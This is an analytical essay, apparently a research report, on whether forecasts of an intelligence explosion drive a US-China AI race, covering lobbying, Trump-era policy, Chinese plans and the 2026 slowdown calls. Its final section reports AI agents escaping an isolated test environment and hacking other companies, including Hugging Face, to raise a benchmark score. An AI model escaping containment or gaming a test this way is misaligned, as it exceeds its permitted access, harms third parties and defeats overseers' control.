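Liu's better evidence is that companies with incompatible aims used the same argument. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that China would not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White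 House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it as a reason for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. Many of these companies had probably decided what they wanted before they thought about China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

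China also served as an example of too much regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry. One witness, the chief executive of DeepMedia, warned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". This warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules would let China win, because if Chinese companies were catching up under strict rules, those rules could not have been much of a handicap.

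By 2026 the argument had reached local disputes about data centres. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Capelouto (2026) reported a theory that Chinese propaganda was partly behind the opposition to the centres. Experts told him this was far-fetched, and that Chinese state media were probably exploiting a dispute Americans had started.

### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

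Trump barely discussed AI during his 2024 campaign. When he did, according to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, he said that AI was "going to happen" and the United States therefore had to lead China. On his first day back in office, he revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, so R1 cannot have been his reason for revoking the order. David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, later said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it.

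The White House published the full policy in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Alone, that phrase could describe a decisive strategic advantage, but the White House also explained what the winner would get: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards", and will enjoy economic and security benefits. This is roughly the position of a company whose operating system runs on most of the world's computers. That position is very valuable, but it can be reached without a self-improving machine and falls far short of the world domination Bostrom describes.

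The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of AI infrastructure, more government buying of AI and pressure on states not to pass AI laws. Trump signed orders the day it was released to promote exports of American AI and speed up permits for data centres. Axios (2025) described the plan as a green light for the industry to move as fast as it liked. Fortune (2025) called the day a victory lap for "accelerationists", people who want AI to develop as quickly as possible.

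Trump used similar language to launch the Genesis Mission, his AI programme for science, in November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) says the country is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the order set no budget, as Scientific American noted, and federal agencies had just lost large amounts of research money.

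The mission's target was also modest compared with forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. That is growth of about 7% a year, far below the yearly doubling of research effort in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast.

### Racing without a takeoff

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. He rejected only the timing, and someone can think AGI is decades away and still expect a fast takeoff when it comes. But AGI that far off gives nobody a reason to race today, so Krishnan must have had other reasons for racing, and the one he gave was market share.

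The evidence about Sacks is less direct. According to Axios, he said on his podcast that he would define winning as the point when "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", meaning American chips, models and software. Woodhouse's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie* describes him as scornful of AI "doomers". Yet he claimed that China was only three to six months behind and would benefit if regulation slowed American companies. When the administration published its plan, he said the United States had to win the race "to remain the leading economic and military power", according to the law firm Katten. He was as alarmed about China as Aschenbrenner was, but his idea of victory did not require superintelligence.

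Both men had ties to the industry, Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Krishnan as a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. They might have played down AGI because regulation and export controls are easier to justify if AGI is close. Policy followed their public statements, whatever they thought privately. In May 2025, Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs. That December, Trump agreed to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

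Selling to China was hard to reconcile with the rest of the rhetoric. Lee (2025), in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, pointed out that in the same week Sacks defended a plan to override state AI laws, saying those laws would let China "race ahead". Lee concluded that China was useful as a threat until American companies wanted to sell to it. Phenomenal World (2025) also gave a commercial reason for the change in export policy, arguing that American technology companies had profited as much as they could from the controls and were looking for markets abroad.

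The Biden and Trump administrations both described AI as a race with China. Some of Biden's officials took AGI seriously, especially after ChatGPT, and his administration restricted chip sales and required safety reports. Trump's officials put less weight on AGI, loosened the restrictions and dropped the reports. The chip policy fits the charge that belief in a decisive prize leads governments to deny technology to their rivals. The safety policy does not, since oversight was stronger under the administration that worried more about AGI. But party may explain the difference in safety policy better than views on superintelligence do, because Republicans and Democrats disagree about regulation of all kinds.

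A race for market share also has no obvious end. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) called it a competition "with no clear prize or finish line". This is not really a race by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, but that may make it harder to stop. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough for the United States to regulate the pace of AI. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. Evaluations had consistently found Chinese models behind, but people responded with worries about another part of the contest.

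### Rules as a handicap

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the race-based argument against regulation the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its proponents believe that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. Abiri leaves aside whether the race is real and asks whether giving up regulation would make a country safer. He thinks the belief rests on three assumptions, and rejects all of them.

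One argument for racing is that going faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly for that, and cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The best answer to Abiri, and to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that an intelligence explosion could make a small gap enormous. But administration officials have denied that AGI is near, so they cannot give that answer. If the technology spreads within months and no takeoff is coming, a few weeks' delay for safety testing would do little harm.

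Abiri also disputes that regulation slows companies down much. He says that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that some companies find good governance speeds up their work. He relies largely on research on environmental law, including a review that found the effects on competitiveness to be generally small. Emissions standards are an imperfect guide to AI, where a test that delays a release by two months may matter more. His remark that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", two makers of electric cars, also understates the role of engineers and subsidies.

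Finally, he disputes the assumption that moving fast makes countries safer overall. In the short term, he argues, unregulated AI helps hostile states with hacking and disinformation. After that it could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long run countries that rush may deploy AGI they cannot control. Since each country would be copying the others' neglect, all of them would end up less safe. The race to the precipice in Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same structure, but there research teams remove the precautions instead of governments.

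American officials have expressed the view that Abiri criticised. When Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI will not do what people intend. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes him and Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China without "European style regulations". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had also warned that a country behind China on AI would be behind in everything, so politicians in both parties feared losing.

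Lobbyists who cited the race with China did not always get the policies they wanted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. One trade association called the ban important in the race against China, and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The ban never became law. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI started a political fund to support candidates who favoured the industry, and it raised over $100 million. Companies would have had less need to spend so much on elections if citing China had been enough to win policy debates.

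### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest case of the race narrative delaying a safety measure came on 21 May 2026, when Trump called off an order on AI and cybersecurity a few hours before he was due to sign it, according to Fortune (2026). He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) reported the same explanation.

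The order probably would not have threatened the lead much. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), it set up a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before public release. It also told federal agencies to use AI to strengthen their network defences, which would presumably have helped against China.

The delay may have had a more mundane cause than China. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several technology executives could not get to the ceremony. Trump also said that he disliked "certain aspects" of the text, which may have had little to do with China. Both explanations could be true. Even if China was only an excuse, Trump expected the public and his own party to accept it, which is some evidence of how far the narrative had spread.

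Concern about an intelligence explosion does not seem to have influenced either side. Officials had drafted the order because they feared that existing models, such as Anthropic's then-unreleased Mythos, could help hackers attack banks and government networks. Trump objected that America was ahead and should stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues record that he said much the same in September 2026, when he rejected calls for regulation from within the industry.

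### Who pays for the race

Companies pay for almost all of the AI race. By 2026 they were promising to spend more than $1 trillion on data centres by 2030, according to McGee in *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*. Spread evenly over five years, that is more than $200 billion a year, over a hundred times the $1.8 billion the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024. The Pentagon's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites as a sign of military interest, were capped at $200 million.

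The comparison is rough because data centres also run ordinary online services, companies do not always keep their promises, and the Pentagon's request leaves out civilian agencies and secret programmes. But even if the government spent ten times what the Pentagon requested, the companies would still spend more than ten times as much as the government. Hass (2026) writes in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* that private investment drives AI in the United States, while state planning drives it in China. Even so, a Chinese state fund for AI start-ups came to only $8.2 billion, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), compared with $100–500 billion for Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI.

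These sums support the commercial explanation that companies race because each fears losing customers to the others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the only race to AGI is between companies "predominantly" based in the United States. If that is right, the US government has described a contest among Californian companies as one between nations, which benefits the companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argues that the arms-race story brings the companies patronage from their own government and possibly from others.

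Government help has consisted mostly of permits, purchases, export promotion and freedom from rules. These cost the Treasury little but can be worth billions to a company. The day after his inauguration, Trump stood beside Sam Altman of OpenAI at the White House to announce Stargate. Trump gave the project his approval, but the money was private.

### What moved the founders

Defenders of the commercial explanation have to explain why companies thought AGI was worth a trillion dollars. Some founders and investors took AGI seriously well before it made anyone rich. Open Philanthropy, which focuses on global catastrophic risks, gave OpenAI $30 million. According to Transformer, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. They then started a company to build the same kind of AI, and it became one of OpenAI's main competitors. In these cases, concern about AI's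 dangers helped bring more companies into the race.

Companies also began linking AGI to competition with China early. In 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman made this appeal a year before Zuckerberg's testimony, so some companies were already using the prospect of AGI that researchers had described to seek support, while others were only resisting rules about data.

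Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later developed the argument into a foreign policy. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that a group of democracies expand their AI quickly and deny chips to their rivals. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming democratic, and those that refused would face a militarily superior alliance. He credited the idea to a RAND draft. So in at least one case, a chief executive took up a researcher's plan and lobbied for part of it. Aschenbrenner's fund, which invests in chips, energy and data centres, grew to more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

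Founders' accounts of their own motives need some caution, because claiming to compete for the future of humanity rather than for subscriptions is flattering and helps with fundraising. Google, Microsoft and Meta already had enormous businesses to protect, and would probably have answered ChatGPT with their own products even if their leaders had never read Bostrom's work on superintelligence. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia profits from the race by supplying most of the competitors, doubts that winning matters much. "Does it really matter who gets there first?" he asked in an interview that Woodhouse quotes.

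Still, ordinary competition does more to explain why companies build AI than how much they spend on it. McGee contrasts American companies, which are concentrating their money on creating superintelligence, with Chinese companies that put adequate AI into factories and hospitals. A company that expected only better chatbots would have less reason to spend so much before seeing profits. Investors have a reason to fund that spending now if they expect AGI, or expect other investors to expect it.

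Critics usually argue that researchers' talk of an intelligence explosion influences officials, who adopt measures in response. That influence on officials is weak in the Trump administration, where Krishnan rejected imminent AGI and Sacks defined winning the race as market share. Researchers also influence founders and investors, whose companies then ask the government for help. Persuading officials to ignore talk of superintelligence would not prevent this, and Krishnan's case suggests that an official who dismisses AGI may still give a company racing towards it most of what it asks for.

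## Whether China took up the race for superintelligence

American companies and officials have justified many of their actions by saying that China is racing them. The last step in the argument that talk of an intelligence explosion fuels an arms race is that China sees the resulting American measures and responds in kind. Public evidence suggests that China wants to lead the world in AI, but not that its government is trying to build superintelligence first. Its clearest responses have been to American export controls, and there is little sign that China was influenced by the idea that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage.

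### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped formulate the charge in 2018 and returned to it in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which circulated as a paper in 2025 and became a book chapter in 2026. He wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

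*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his reasons at greater length. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he found that the stronger versions of the race narrative came almost exclusively from the West and did not match how people in China described competition in AI. Many of the people promoting the narrative also stood to gain from it through investments, looser rules or political influence.

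Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny that an intelligence explosion could happen, and he considers it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that only one of the two supposed racers seems to have this in mind, and he thinks the mismatch is itself dangerous. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if governments had held very different ideas of what the bomb could do. The mismatch is a problem for the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and his co-authors, which needs Washington and Beijing to have similar ideas about when an AI project becomes intolerable.

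His title makes a stronger claim than his text, which says the narrative "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". The qualification matters because a country can compete hard in AI without trying to reach superintelligence first. R. David Edelman said on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that both sides use the idea of a race for their own purposes, the Americans more so, but that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China". If he is right, China may talk less about a race than the United States does and still be competing.

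### Government plans

In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic over whether China is racing to AGI. The Believer first cites China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan, so the plan can hardly have been a response to those fears. The Skeptic answers that Beijing's priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

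That same year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". China had a much-publicised AI "megaproject", but according to ChinaTalk, the government spent only about $300 million on it, spread over dozens of small research projects.

The Believer has stronger evidence from spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of "artificial general intelligence". But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". A couple of months later, an article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, explained it as AI that can do many kinds of task, rather than specialised AI. The industry ministry then included the term in a funding round that also covered the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips, about 1% as many as in the 100,000-chip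 clusters that American companies were building. The Politburo made its statement a few months after ChatGPT came out and a year before "Situational Awareness", so if it was reacting to anything American, it was most likely ChatGPT.

AI Plus, the Chinese government's main plan for AI, aims to apply the technology across the economy. Transformer reports that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with demographic change. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* likewise describes the aim as turning AI into infrastructure. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) also made the comparison with electricity to Congress in 2021.

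Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said on the podcast Your Undivided Attention that a state that had five million leading chips and wanted a Manhattan Project would probably not tell local officials all over the country to use AI in healthcare and manufacturing. This is a reason to doubt that China is racing in private, though a government could publish such a plan and still do so.

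He assumes that chips are scarce. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate thinks they are less scarce than people suppose, because China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Most went to small, scattered data centres, many of which were underused. Either way, the government does not seem to be running a crash programme. If chips are scarce, it is encouraging people to use them in hospitals and factories, and if they are plentiful, it has chosen not to concentrate them.

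Regulation has also slowed Chinese companies. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023 but couldn't release it to the public until the government finished its rules and granted a licence months later. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer fairly dismisses this statement as diplomacy, but the wait for a licence did set Baidu back.

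Some Chinese officials and scientists describe AI as a contest between nations. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had briefed President Xi Jinping on AI, called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The chairman of the Bank of China has called large AI models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". Both statements are close to securitizing language, although neither man described a permanent victory.

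ChinaTalk concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. One reader who had taken part in unofficial talks on AI said he had met more sceptics than believers there. The evidence has shifted slightly since then. In its five-year plan, released in March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer reads as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach. That reading is reasonable, but a sentence in a national plan is more official than a newspaper article, and a later plan could build on it.

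### What company leaders want

Chinese company leaders are much more openly ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said "our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said AGI was his company's "ultimate goal" because half of the world's economic output consists of wages, so AGI would create the world's largest industry.

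Superintelligence had also entered the discussion in China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite as contrary evidence an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* had already listed Alibaba among the established companies aiming for it. Before that, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, had spoken of research on "superintelligence and superalignment". Superalignment was the name of Aschenbrenner's team at OpenAI, so Tang had probably been following what American laboratories said about superintelligence. His remark is the best evidence that such talk reached China, but he is a company founder rather than an official.

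A company's ambitions are a poor guide to its government's. In Washington, too, an adviser dismissed imminent AGI while American companies spent enormous sums pursuing it. But American companies have more money to pursue it than Chinese ones do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including from its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for data centres and other computing infrastructure, or about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon invested in 2024.

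The largest Chinese investment figure may not reflect interest in superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a government investment of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, as a sign that Beijing was becoming interested in the race. According to ChinaTalk, the state-owned Bank of China was to provide the money over five years, partly as loans, bonds, insurance and leasing. The money would also support robotics, biological manufacturing and new materials. Banks that lend to such businesses usually expect repayment, so they are unlikely to back a gamble on superintelligence.

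The companies also complain about the same things as ordinary businesses. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next in January 2026, where leading researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke. In a panel discussion published as Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tencent's Yao Shunyu named three obstacles: China lacked advanced chips and the machines to make them, business customers were reluctant to pay, and too few people would bet on a completely new approach. Tang wanted the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and treat small firms as fairly as big ones.

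One Chinese school of thought complicates the contrast between an American focus on AGI and a Chinese focus on applications. According to Transformer, several prominent scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that true AGI will need a body and interaction with the physical world. For someone who believes this, spending on robots is work towards AGI, which an American looking only for giant data centres could miss.

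### Chips and travel

China's government set up its first "big fund" for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the US export controls. A third round, worth $47 billion, followed the controls. This investment is the most obvious candidate for a response to the United States, and the controls probably made self-sufficiency more urgent. But Beijing already wanted it, and ordinary economic and military reasons would be enough to justify the spending.

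Beijing's decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 after the Trump administration approved the sales is more revealing, because the limits hurt Chinese developers, who were short of good chips. If Beijing had expected superintelligence within a couple of years, and expected the first country to have it to dominate the rest, it would probably have let them buy all the H200s they could get. Limiting imports makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest and does not want to depend on a supplier that has cut it off before.

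Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, similarly compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. American talk of a decisive prize may have contributed indirectly, if it made the 2022 chip controls broader. But Beijing had to deal with the loss of the chips whatever the Americans' reasons for withholding them.

Reported travel warnings are harder to reconcile with the view that nobody in China is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that by 2025 China had warned its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that Americans might press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had counted the movement of researchers between countries as evidence that no race was under way, so the warnings count against their argument.

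The warnings also resemble Aschenbrenner's proposal to limit American researchers' freedom to leave in order to prevent leaks, but there is no evidence that Beijing copied him. The fear of detention was about how the American government might act in any dispute, including one over trade. The fear of leaks shows that Beijing valued its companies' knowledge, as it might value knowledge of batteries or jet engines.

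### Xi's warnings and the reply to Amodei

In June 2026 Xi warned of a "loss of control" over AI, and in July he said countries must work together to keep it under human control, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. "Loss of control" could mean several things in Chinese politics. Guo and Zhang found that Chinese policy texts associate AI safety most closely with stability, so an official who talks about control may be thinking of rumours and protests.

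But some Chinese officials probably mean what safety researchers mean. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, describes national standards that explicitly cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control. As ChinaTalk's Believer points out, people have little reason to fear AI will threaten humanity's survival unless they think it could become extremely powerful. Xi's remarks are therefore some evidence that Beijing no longer regards AI as just a new kind of electricity, though they do not show that he expects superintelligence soon or wants to have it first.

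Unlike the congressional commission of 2024, Xi spoke publicly about the danger and said nothing comparable about a prize. He is therefore a counterexample to the critics' account of what officials take from talk of an intelligence explosion. Yet his concern did not lead him to support a slowdown. Leia Wang, a Carnegie scholar, told CBS News that the Chinese government rejected calls for one because it saw them as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

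In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. He wanted the United States and its partners to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that they would have room to slow down. Aschenbrenner had also proposed using a lead to work on safety. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans would be careful only as long as China stayed behind. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" served only to disrupt the global governance of AI.

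This is Beijing's most direct response to American framing, since the ministry objected to how Amodei described China. It may also have been objecting to the chip controls, which he supports, and Beijing would probably have refused a slowdown however he had phrased it. Rapley argues that Chinese developers do not yet seem close to AI that improves itself, so the authorities regard a runaway system as an American problem for the Americans to solve by slowing down. A country that is behind also has an obvious reason to reject a pause that would keep it behind. But treating a runaway system as an American problem makes sense only if Chinese leaders doubt that it would harm China too, or expect the Americans to stop in time.

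American framing may have had more effect on China's internal debate. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its plan for winning the race. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, and someone hoping for a milder American policy would have reason to make it. If it is typical, though, race talk can do harm even without setting off a Chinese crash programme, because it weakens the people who would argue against one.

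### What a secret programme might leave visible

Rendall and colleagues conclude only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public". The Politburo does not publish its deliberations, so a secret effort could go unnoticed, much as someone reading American newspapers in 1943 would have learned little about the Manhattan Project.

A large secret programme would still be hard to hide completely. It would need many chips in a few places and the power stations to run them. Transformer reported in 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Leading researchers might also stop publishing, as American physicists had when Flyorov detected the bomb project from their silence in 1942. China's best-known AI researchers were still appearing on conference panels in January 2026, and DeepSeek had let anyone download its R1 model.

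China could be keeping its options open with a small programme that might leave no such signs, much as Stalin did with the bomb until Hiroshima. ChinaTalk suggested that a change of course would show up as a radical centralisation of resources and a change of tone in public statements. The tone has changed a little since 2025, but there is no public sign of such centralisation. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may still feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold.

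Theft is the strategy hardest to detect from public sources. A government that planned to steal the model weights after American companies had paid to develop superintelligence would have little need for giant data centres of its own until late in the process. Until then it could concentrate on using AI in factories and hospitals, and would look like a government with no interest in superintelligence.

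## The calls to slow down in September 2026 and the government response

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and asked governments to help slow it down. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had called for preparations. These appeals are the most direct test of the claim that talk of an intelligence explosion fuels arms races, because the people making them treated an explosion as possibly near while asking for restraint. President Trump answered that the United States had to win, and in November his administration tightened limits on China's access to American chips. But the administration also reached a voluntary safety accord with the companies, agreed to talk to China about AI accidents, and announced no crash programme to build superintelligence. Most of its safety measures look more like a response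 to a hacking incident in July than to forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

### The break-in and the July letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, 2026).

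A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's view that AI development may one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". This describes the start of an intelligence explosion without mentioning a prize for whoever leads it.

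### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei went further on 12 September and asked for an immediate slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because, he wrote, it was getting better at building its successors. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved than OpenAI's, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

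He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to check, while training continued. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help because competition law restricts such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

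Amodei had not supported the 2023 calls for a pause because he thought the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This reasonably answers the objection that slowing AI would also slow safety research. But someone who wanted to postpone a slowdown again could use the same argument, since researchers will learn even more from next year's models.

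The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Late in September, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others in a paper about the same danger.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with an outline for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its proposals, including risk assessments before companies train advanced models and a government power to block unsafe ones. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had already delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks.

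A fixed wait would slow an intelligence explosion most when it was fastest. If AI needed a year to build its successor, a 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about a quarter. If it needed 30 days, the wait would make each cycle four times as long. But a rival that ignored the rule would then build four generations for every one the careful country built, which is why Amodei thinks so much about China.

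### From an entente to a speed limit

Two years earlier, Amodei had wanted democracies to speed up. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed an alliance of democracies, which he called an "entente". In early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted at the start of an interview with him.

The Anthropic CEO's view of domestic rules changed first. In a January 2026 essay, he still wanted democracies to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes him. His examples of what to avoid included mass surveillance and fully autonomous swarms of weapons.

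That June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing extremely fast while political institutions were almost too slow to respond. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that made companies disclose information. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he now wanted compulsory outside testing, modeled on aircraft inspections, and a government agency that could withdraw dangerous models. He attributed the change to how good Anthropic's own model Mythos had turned out to be at hacking.

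His view of China hardly changed. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. In late July, within days of the employees' letter, he warned that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than America's, according to Willison. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that his September essay again backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wanted better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's outputs.

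In 2024, democracies' lead in AI was meant to help them press other countries into joining them, but by 2026 its main purpose was to give them time in reserve, as it had been for Aschenbrenner. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's rule as letting democracies slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

Bauschard quotes Amodei's argument for joining the two aims. If the Chinese projects got ahead, they would run the risks of losing control that American companies were trying to avoid. If they kept control anyway, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. On this view, a country that slows down by more than its lead gets neither safety nor security.

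### How much time a lead would buy

If American companies were seven months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would last 14 months. The Americans would make seven months' worth of ordinary progress in that time, so the slowdown would give them seven extra months. Amodei wanted a year or two, which would require a lead of 12 to 24 months at the same halved pace.

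Trump claimed a lead of about that size in September, putting it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and adding that some people said two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei's reasoning implies that such a lead would let the United States be careful, but Trump concluded that the country should not slow down.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, puts China only six or seven months behind but argues that a slowdown would shrink the American lead by less than the length of the slowdown. Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American companies, whether through distillation, stolen secrets or methods those companies have already proved. Without such help, the article estimates, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers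 would have less to draw on. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate research, would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it, so the United States could regulate without waiting for China to agree.

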